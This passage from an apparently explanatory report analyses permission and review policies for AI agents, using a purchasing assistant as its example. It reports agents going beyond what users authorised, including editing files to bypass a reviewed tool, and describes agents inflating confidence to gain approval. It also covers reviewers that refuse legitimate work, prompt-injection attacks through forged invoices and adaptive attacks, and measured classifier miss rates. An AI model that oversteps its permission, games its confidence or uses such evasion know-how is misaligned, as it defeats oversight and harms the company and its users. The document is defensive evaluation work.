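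A conformal threshold sets the cut-off from past errors, and its guarantee holds even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated. Suppose the company has scores for 99 payments that turned out to be wrong, and lets a new payment through only if its score is above the fifth-highest of these. If the next wrong payment resembles the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so its chance of getting through is at most 5 in 100.

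The guarantee covers the share of wrong payments that pass, not the share of passed payments that are wrong. It also can't make a poor score useful. The agent in the earlier example failed 65 tasks and gave 27 of them its highest score, 0.9. With a 5 percent limit, the conformal threshold would have to be 0.9. No task would score above that, so every task would go to an employee. The method doesn't help either once the agent has a reason to distort its score. Lovén and colleagues list conformal prediction among the settings their result covers, and predict that a model that gains from passing will learn to look more like the normal cases.

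The preferred repairs either have another model report confidence in place of the acting agent or limit what the report can achieve. In the first, a separate model called a critic estimates the chance of success and is rewarded only for accuracy. Because approval doesn't affect its reward, the critic does best by reporting its true estimate. The theorem requires the critic to know as much about the task as the acting agent does. If the critic's estimates are off by about 0.05, the Brier score worsens by only 0.0025, but tasks within about 0.05 of the threshold can be wrongly approved or blocked. A critic can therefore look well calibrated and still approve many tasks it should block.

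*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) argues that for robots that act or defer according to a score, calibration error and AUC (which measures ranking) don't directly show whether two estimators lead to different decisions. A company choosing between critics should therefore compare which payments each would let through at the threshold it actually uses.

A critic with no stake in approval can still be inaccurate. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, second agents that only judged the work were far too confident. For the purchasing assistant, a simple statistical estimate based on how clear the scan is and whether there is a matching purchase order may do better than another language model. The estimate should not rely on the assistant's own explanation of why a payment is right, because an assistant trained to win approval could learn to write persuasive explanations.

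In the second repair, the company decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and sends the rest to someone competent. This works only if software enforces the list, since the agent would still gain from getting around it.

| Repair | Plain miscalibration | Incentive to inflate | Manipulation by the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating on past outcomes | Yes, while tasks stay similar | No | No |
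| Training on outcomes | Partly | Only if nothing in the reward pays for approval | No, unless training includes realistic forgeries |
| Agreement across runs or models | Partly; shared errors remain | Partly, if nobody selects for agreement | No, if every run reads the same forged text |
| Conformal threshold | Limits the errors that pass, but can't improve the ranking | No | No; forgeries don't resemble past errors |
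| Separate estimator with no stake in approval | Not by itself | Yes | Only if its evidence is something the sender can't write |

The last column is the weakest because, as with other scores, past cases are a poor guide to inputs that an attacker has chosen. If a forged invoice misleads the assistant, it may also mislead five runs or a second model that read the same invoice. The separate estimator can avoid this problem by checking the purchase order or the register, but the provenance rules already require that check for an account number.

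### What practitioners advise

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme that uses an agent's stated confidence mainly to penalize it. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. One check compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy, and the penalty for a failure doubles if the agent was overconfident. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, from read-only access to full access with checks only afterwards. An agent is promoted only if its score stays above the next tier's threshold for all 50 actions, but it is demoted immediately if a separate safety measure drops too low. A rule that forbids an action overrides all rules that permit it.

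The double penalty makes sense because confident errors are the most likely to get past a gate. But the post gives no test results and describes no matching penalty for excessive caution. If a company tuned its agents to keep their scores high, the agents might learn to understate their confidence, which would cause more reviews without improving their judgement.

The top tier is harder to justify for payments. After fifty correct actions in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on an agent's failure rate is still about one in 17. AWS advises elsewhere that a person should approve irreversible actions, and a company that adopts the scheme should keep that rule in every tier.

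Under guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, high-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score, and low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. AWS's *Agentic security*, which introduces the guidance, describes a similar division for suspicious behaviour, with software containing some of it immediately and people judging the rest.

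For the purchasing assistant, no level of stated confidence would be enough to release a first payment to a new account, though it could make a 40-euro payment to a familiar account based on its stated confidence. All the evidence so far supports the first half of the guidance. The second half limits the loss from each action, but an overstated confidence report can still lead to permission being granted, and many small payments can add up to a large loss.

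### Letting confidence only tighten

The provenance rules already prevent a high confidence score from overriding a refusal. A stricter rule also prevents it from turning "ask" into "allow", so confidence can only remove permissions. The software first uses the source of the data, the size of the payment and the company's records to decide what the assistant may do, and only then checks the confidence score.

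For a single small payment, the stricter rule can look the same as the SANS and AWS guidance, since under both the assistant pays when its confidence is high and asks when it is low. But under the stricter rule, the company must decide beforehand that the policy would be acceptable even if the assistant reported a confidence of 1.0 every time. The company can check this by replacing every confidence report in its records with 1.0 and counting the payments that would have gone through.

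*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar check that varied an AI's reported confidence while holding the other evidence fixed. The paper's policy granted practically the same authority throughout. This result followed from the experiment's design, in which reported confidence had no effect on the evidence or the risk. The check is still useful for a policy whose inner workings are less clear.

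Under the stricter rule, an agent that gains from acting alone still has an incentive to inflate its confidence, since it does better if it never reports low confidence. But inflating can't get it more permissions than it would have had if nobody had asked for its confidence. The same limit applies when a forged email makes the assistant certain.

Arghal and colleagues' experiment gives some direct support for treating high and low confidence reports differently. Their model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail, but low confidence on only about 2 percent of those it would probably complete. If the two kinds of task were equally common, about 96 percent of its low reports would be correct, compared with 64 percent of its high ones. Low reports from such a model are worth acting on, but they can't be the main protection because they would miss more than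 half of the tasks likely to fail.

The rule causes needless stops. Suppose the assistant may pay 100 invoices a month without asking, and 5 of them have a wrong amount that costs 100 euros to sort out. It reports low confidence on 20 invoices, including 3 of the wrong ones. Checking all 20 at 8 euros each costs 160 euros and prevents 300 euros of losses, so the company gains 140 euros even though 17 of the stops were needless. If the reports were no better than chance, the 20 would include only one wrong invoice, and the company would lose 60 euros a month. At these prices, checking saves money only if more than 8 percent of the low-confidence invoices are wrong. The company can measure that share directly, and the confidence reports don't have to be accurate probabilities.

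The second cost comes from permissions that the assistant never gets. Suppose another 30 invoices a month go to an employee by default because they have no purchase order, although the assistant is right about 97 percent of them. Paying them without review would save 8 euros each and lose an average of 3, so the rule costs 150 euros a month. For harmless actions such as saving drafts, the loss from withholding permission may be greater than the risk it avoids.

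A company can recover much of that money without relying on the assistant's stated confidence. Once its records of checked invoices show that this kind is right more than 92 percent of the time, it can widen the default permission for all of them, subject to each supplier's monthly limit. It can still send an individual invoice to an employee when the assistant's confidence is low.

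## Sending doubtful actions to a reviewer

Under the purchasing assistant's policy, an employee reviews invoices that have no purchase order and payments the assistant is unsure about. The thresholds for paying, asking and refusing were set as if this employee never made mistakes. Real reviewers miss errors, and if they miss enough, asking is no longer worthwhile. The reviewer can be a person or a separate model. Most of the evidence on both kinds of reviewer comes from coding agents, whose users may have to approve dozens of shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in a day.

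### How carefully people review

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. About 62 percent of users have at some point avoided reviews by turning off permission checks or telling the software not to ask again about shell commands.

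To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Claude Code's classifier, a model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

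The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Adding a tester behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database could be damaged might read more carefully. Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But people who choose manual approval may give Claude different work from people who choose the classifier, and a model graded the harm.

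People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excess actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the required ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. Some of the excess actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved.

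In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven excess ones. Participants then approved 46 percent of the excess actions the model had caught. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the excess actions that the software referred to them. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 percent of the excess actions.

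Some approval prompts give users too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In another 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

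### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026 as part of an optional "auto mode". *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan. It handles a proposed action as follows:

1. The software allows actions that only read, such as opening or searching files. It also follows the user's own narrow permission rules, but suspends broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python script.
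2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
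5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After repeated blocks, the software turns to the user.

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches (parallel versions of the code) that it chose itself.

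The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. The software removes the agent's text because that text could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes tool results because hostile text enters through them, and the separate injection probe checks those instead. If a file contains an order to send passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't need to read the file to block the tool call that would send them. Anthropic also found that the classifier caught fewer unauthorised actions when it received the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it caught the most but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

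With this design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. In the purchasing assistant, it couldn't tell whether an account number came from the register or from an email. This kind of classifier therefore can't replace the label rule.

The table shows the error rates Anthropic published in March 2026. An overeager action is one the agent means to be helpful but that goes beyond what the user authorised.

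| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through many dangerous actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

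In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user's consent covered. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. In later tests by Anthropic and its contractors, it missed roughly 7 to 12 percent of dangerous actions, depending on the test and the version. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

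### When the permission is ambiguous

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on cases where the limits of the user's permission were hard to judge. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of task: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the same list contains similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. A second model judged every action against a fixed rule for which targets each prompt authorised. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

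The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe because they went beyond the user's permission, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81 percent. 51 of these 115 actions were edits to files in the project folder, and the classifier never reviews such edits. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the lists directly. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones.

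Ji and colleagues point out that their 81 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also tested only one model, on synthetic tasks, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. But both sets of results show that the classifier has trouble judging how far consent extends. In the stress test, it often flagged commands that affected many targets, but rarely flagged the deletion of a single branch belonging to someone else. To tell whose branch it was, the classifier would have needed information that it is designed not to receive.

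The gap with file edits can affect any policy that requires review only for calls to particular tools. If the purchasing assistant could edit the file that the bank software reads to get the day's payments, it could pay anyone without calling the payment tool.

*Ajar* (2026) found that the classifier's decision can depend on where an instruction appears. Auto mode refused some calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, but allowed every call tested when the same instruction was in the user's message. This fits the design, since the classifier looks for permission in the user's words. But it means that when an employee pastes a supplier's email into a request, the classifier may treat instructions in the email as the employee's own.

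### Reviewers that can read the permission

A reviewer may judge consent better if it can read the evidence of that consent. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in October by keeping the action the same and changing only the evidence that permits it. For example, a refund is lawful while an employee has active authority to issue it, but forbidden once that authority is revoked. Each of the 50 scenarios has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that always blocks gets half the versions wrong.

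Jing and colleagues tested eight set-ups on 160 cases, half permitted and half forbidden. The reviewing models received the policy, the request and the evidence of permission. Two set-ups, using Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged every case correctly. NVIDIA's Nemotron allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content and wasn't built to judge permission, allowed 72 of them.

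An operator could therefore try giving the classifier a few trusted records, such as the register entry and the purchase order, while still withholding the email. The classifier could then check what the company had agreed to without reading anything the sender wrote. Neither Anthropic nor Jing and colleagues report testing this.

Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. On 1,215 further requests, taken from public examples for two access-control systems, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. When Jing and colleagues also required Safeguard's approval, this prevented the one wrong approval but caused 171 lawful requests to be refused. If those requests had been payments worth 40 euros each to the company, it would have lost 6,840 euros to prevent one wrong payment of 4,000 euros. If it instead sent the 171 refusals to a competent employee at 8 euros each, it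 would spend 1,368 euros to prevent the same wrong payment, and the second reviewer would be worth having.

An action may be blocked because the reviewer failed to return a usable decision. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to explain its decisions in a structured form, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The software blocked all of these, so a count of prevented attacks would have made the reviewer look excellent even though most of its reviews had failed. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every decision usable. An operator should therefore count failed reviews separately from refusals, and check how many legitimate actions go through.

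### The argument for a sandbox

A sandbox uses fixed rules to restrict which files and network addresses the agent can reach, without judging the agent's actions. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) argues that this is more trustworthy than protection based on a model, which may respond differently each time.

After Anthropic published the tester study, Willison accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he noted that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have stopped every prompt injection in a commissioned test. Later that month, an outside researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode. Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) therefore argues again for running agents in a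 container or virtual machine, with limited network access and no access to passwords or keys. In *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026), he describes a variant in which the agent's code runs inside the sandbox and the agent runs outside it.

Anthropic objects that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance. Each new capability needs its own configuration, and any task that requires network access weakens the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't check whether an action inside its limits is correct. The purchasing assistant has to reach the bank, so its sandbox must allow that connection and wouldn't stop a wrong payment of 4,000 euros. But the sandbox could block connections to almost every other address and keep contracts and passwords out of the assistant's reach.

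Willison is right that fixed limits should come first, because every reviewer tested on agents' own actions has missed some dangerous ones. A reviewer is still useful for doubtful actions within those limits.

### What a weak reviewer is worth

With a perfect reviewer, asking about a 4,000-euro payment is best when the probability p that it is correct is between 0.2 and 0.998. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches only a share d of wrong payments, but still approves all correct ones. A wrong payment now gets through with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so the average result of asking is

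pB − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

As before, B is the gain from a correct payment (40 euros), c is the cost of a review (8 euros) and L is the loss from a wrong payment (4,000 euros). Asking is better than refusing when

p > (c + (1 − d)L) / (B + (1 − d)L)

and paying without asking is better than asking when

p > 1 − c/(dL)

The table applies these formulas using catch rates from Anthropic's tester study. Those rates are for shell commands, so they are only an illustration. An employee who checks invoices may catch a higher or lower share.

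| Share of errors caught | Refuse | Ask | Pay without asking | Average result of asking when p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.998 | Above 0.998 | Gain of 31.60 euros |
| 89% | Below 0.933 | 0.933 to 0.998 | Above 0.998 | Gain of 27.20 euros |
| 13.6% | Below 0.990 | Never | Above 0.990 | Loss of 2.96 euros |

If the reviewer catches 89 percent of errors, the company should refuse many payments that it would have sent to a perfect reviewer. When p is 0.8, one payment in five is wrong, and even a few missed errors cost more than the correct payments earn.

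If a reviewer catches 13.6 percent of wrong payments, asking is better than refusing only when p is above about 0.991. But paying without asking is better than asking when p is above about 0.985, so asking is never the best choice. At these prices, asking can be best only if the reviewer catches at least 20 percent of wrong payments. The testers caught less than that even early in their sessions.

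Limiting the possible loss makes the policy less dependent on the reviewer. If payments can go only to accounts in the register, so that a mistake costs about 100 euros, asking a reviewer who catches 89 percent is worthwhile when p is between about 0.37 and 0.91. That is much closer to the range for a perfect reviewer, 0.2 to 0.92. Asking the weaker reviewer is still never best, but the company can pay without a review when p is above 0.71.

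### What to ask, and how often

People seem to review better when the prompt describes a plan or an effect. The high rejection rate for plans is only indirect evidence, because users may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different approach. But Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions of each action, did far better than testers who read commands. For a payment to Halden, the prompt could state that 4,000 euros will go to the account on file since 2020, that the purchase order was for 3,600, and that the bank can't recall the money. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. Ordinary software should write the prompt from the tool call and the company's records, because an assistant that has read a forged email may repeat the forger's story when it describes the payment.

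Approval should cover only the exact action that the employee saw. Jing and colleagues treat a change of amount or recipient as a new request. The payment software can do the same by storing the approved supplier, account, amount and invoice number, comparing them with the tool call just before the money moves, and cancelling the approval after one use. Without this check, the assistant could get approval for 400 euros and then pay 4,000. Past approvals also shouldn't count as permission for new payments, because people may keep approving out of habit or fatigue, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns.

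An employee can approve a plan without giving up this precision. Once a week, the assistant could list twelve payments with the supplier, account and amount for each. If the employee approves the list, the software would allow only those twelve payments. The employee makes one decision instead of twelve, but may skim the list, so any payment that differs from its purchase order should appear at the top.

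Part of the case for sending fewer actions to a reviewer comes from a simulation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When that number was 25, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through if all 125 actions in the test were sent to the reviewer, compared with 42 percent if only the riskiest 64 percent were sent. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue, which is supported by the decline Anthropic measured in long sessions.

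An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In the simulation, when a policy sent most routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40 percent chance of approval. Someone who can write to the company's mailbox could send many small, plausible invoices before a forged one. The company should therefore limit how many requests from new or unknown senders reach the employee each day, and hold the rest.

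Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's experiment, participants who had set their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the excess actions they were asked about. The sessions were too short to show much effect of fatigue, so the result doesn't refute Turan, but it does suggest that the company should also remove decisions that an employee shouldn't be able to make with one click.

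Claude Code has a category of this kind. In auto mode, the classifier's rules never let it approve sending secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. For the purchasing assistant, a payment to an account outside the register belongs in the same category, so the prompt should have no "approve" button for it. The assistant can propose the payment again only after finance staff have confirmed the new account and updated the register.

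## Testing the policy before and after release

Before release, the company has to test its purchasing assistant with attacks, honest mistakes and ordinary work. Each test should report four numbers together: the share of useful tasks completed, the share of attacks that succeeded, the share of legitimate actions blocked, and the number of questions the assistant asked people. A policy nobody would want can score very well on any one of these. For example, an assistant that refuses every payment stops every fraud, and so does one that asks an employee about every payment, if the test assumes that the employee never makes a mistake.

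### How AgentDojo keeps score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a travel agency and a bank. Each test case combines a user's task, such as paying the bill in a certain file, with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The software plants the attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read during the task. After the run, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

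The benchmark reports task completion without attacks, task completion under attack, and attack success. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that these measures overlap, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. The first release had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and version 1.2.1 has 949 cases. These cases reuse a much smaller set of tasks and goals, because the software pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker's goal. For example, the banking environment's 144 cases come from 16 tasks and nine goals.

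A failed attack doesn't always mean the agent resisted. In one travel case, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one but never both, and the benchmark counts doing only one as a failed attack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can test whether an agent is capable of the attacker's task by running that task alone, as if the user had asked for it.

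None of the three measures counts how often the agent asks the user for clarification. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, to measure its resistance to attacks alone. A company testing its own assistant should keep the normal prompt and count the clarifying questions.

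### Longer tasks and adaptive attackers

Newer benchmarks have mostly extended AgentDojo rather than replaced it. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. AgentDojo's documents also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds. AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, and every task requires the agent to replan and to follow a helpful instruction from an outside source. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

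The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o, in percent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 56 | 38 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55 | 52 | 28 |
| PIGuard (detects injections) | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Progent (limits tool calls) | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| DRIFT (plans first, then checks changes) | 30 | 27 | 1 |

PIGuard and Progent have low attack rates mainly because their agents complete hardly any tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They too told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so in a real company the agents might have asked about some of the tasks they failed to complete.

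Tests that use fixed attack texts also overstate how well a defence works if it has learned to recognise those texts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an adaptive attacker to both benchmarks. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, guesses why some worked better than others, and writes a new one. Its only feedback is how often each attempt succeeded. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks, but 28 percent of the adapted ones succeeded. Of the five defences with near-zero attack success rates on fixed attacks, only Progent kept the rate low against adapted ones.

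Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to a document. "Do whatever Anna's email asks" is therefore a riskier test case than "Pay Halden's October invoice". The company should word its test requests the way its employees word real ones.

Other tests use more varied environments or more persistent attackers. Ma and colleagues describe DTap, which has over fifty simulated environments modelled on products such as PayPal and Google Workspace. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for personal devices, describes a test on AgentDojo's 949 cases in which the attacker could revise each attempt up to six times.

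### Pairing permitted and forbidden actions

The two cases in a paired test, like the one Jing and colleagues gave their reviewers, differ only in whether the action is authorised. For the purchasing assistant, one case could be a 4,000-euro payment to Halden with an open purchase order, and the other could be the same payment after someone has cancelled the order. The assistant passes only if it makes the first payment and holds the second.

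Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, turn this into a score. Let D be 1 if the forbidden action went ahead and 0 if it didn't, and let A be 1 if the authorised action was completed and 0 if it wasn't. The score for the pair is

C = (1 − D) × A

The result depends on whether C is calculated for each pair before averaging. Suppose a policy allows both payments in 50 of 100 pairs and blocks both in the other 50. It blocks half of the forbidden payments and completes half of the authorised ones, so the separate averages are both 50%. But C is 0 for every pair, because the policy treats the two payments in each pair the same way.

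The researchers applied the score to teams of agents that each hold part of a confidential record. In one experiment, they kept the proposed action and the rules fixed and changed only the information available to the checking software. When the software checked each message separately, 413 of 480 forbidden actions went ahead, because no single message contained the whole record. When it checked the messages together, none did. The agents completed 459 of 480 authorised actions in each case.

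In another experiment, each task involved two records of the same type, one the agents had to send and one they had to withhold. A reviewer that knew only the type of content usually withheld the forbidden record but never handled both records correctly. Tying each permission to a particular record, and having ordinary software remove the forbidden one before the action ran, raised the average score to about 99 percent. The scenarios were constructed, and the test checked only for word-for-word disclosure.

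Zhang and colleagues also adapted 24 scenarios from AgentDojo for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's standard attack texts had triggered none of the target actions during development, so the researchers told the agent to attempt the attacker's action as well as the user's task. Without their software, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 21 scenarios and completed the user's task in 9. With the software, it never carried out the attacker's action and completed the user's task in 21, although 4 of the 24 runs still ended in a state that AgentDojo's check counts as a violation. Because the agent was told to attempt the attacker's action, the test measures how well the software blocks such actions, but not how often an attack would lead the agent to attempt them.

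Paired tests should count the agent's questions separately. *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes asking for permission from asking for information, and uses human judgements to determine when an agent asks too often or too rarely. It also cites AgentBoundary, a test in which models blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. A company should therefore include some alarming but legitimate requests in its tests, such as an urgent first payment, already approved by finance staff, to a new supplier.

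### What strict permissions cost

Even without attackers, stricter permissions make an agent less successful and more expensive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each, at three levels of restriction. The first level gave the agents full administrator rights and an open network. The second removed the administrator rights. The third also limited the agents to a fixed list of websites and let them write to only a few folders. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, which appeared as ordinary error messages. Accomplish AI, where the researchers work, funded the study.

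At the strictest level, every agent succeeded less often and cost more per task. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, 16 percent, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21 percent. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents are unreliable.

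Part of the loss came from seven tasks that no agent could have completed, because they required something the strictest policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. Most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, and agents rarely stopped early. The tests also contained errors. One checking program looked for a tool in a folder that the agents couldn't write to. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected it, success on that task rose from 0 to 80.6 percent.

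A company can predict many of these losses without running a model. For 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the success rate on those tasks barely changed. For another 32, the researchers had to write a new solution, and these tasks accounted for 83.5 percent of the extra failures. Before the company releases the purchasing assistant, an employee could try a few routine payments under its exact permissions to find any that those permissions would prevent the assistant from completing.

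### None in 720

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see in advance, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to serious harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Product and mode | Models | Attack success |
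|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | Latest Claude models, average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

So few attacks on the Claude models succeeded with the checks off that the test can't show how much auto mode added. Codex's Auto-review cut successful attacks from about 137 to 42. The attacker had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to any of the models tested. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic's account gives no figures for useful tasks completed or legitimate actions blocked in this evaluation.

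A zero still allows for a range of true rates. If each attack has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

95 percent upper bound ≈ 3/n

If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the rate of bad proposals is 0.42 percent. But ten runs of one scenario may all fail for the same reason. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the effective sample size is 72 and the bound is 4.2 percent. With 500 hostile emails a year, a 4.2 percent rate would lead to 21 bad proposals, and a 0.42 percent rate to about two. The right bound probably lies between these two, and a tester can narrow the range more by adding scenarios than by repeating old ones.

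Neither bound applies to attacks unlike those in the test. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on both auto mode and Auto-review in which the user asks the agent to check outside code for security problems. Sonnet 5 is among the affected models.

The same caution applies to a false positive rate of zero. *CodeIPI*, a public test of coding agents from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no false positives for any model, but it has only ten harmless samples. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few samples. The exact upper bound is about 26 percent, so an agent with no false positives on this test could still wrongly flag one harmless sample in four.

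### Thresholds too strict to check

Under the 3/n bound, the company would need about 1,500 correct payments in a row to confirm an error rate below 0.2 percent. A single error raises the requirement to about 2,400 payments. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, half the permitted rate, would still have only a 22 percent chance of making 1,500 payments without a mistake. For payments of 40,000 euros, where the threshold was 0.9998, the company would need 15,000 correct payments in a row, or more than 12 years of invoices at a hundred a month.

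Checking stated confidence also takes many cases. If the assistant's true success rate is s, the number of outcomes needed for a gap of size g to stand out from chance is roughly

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / g²

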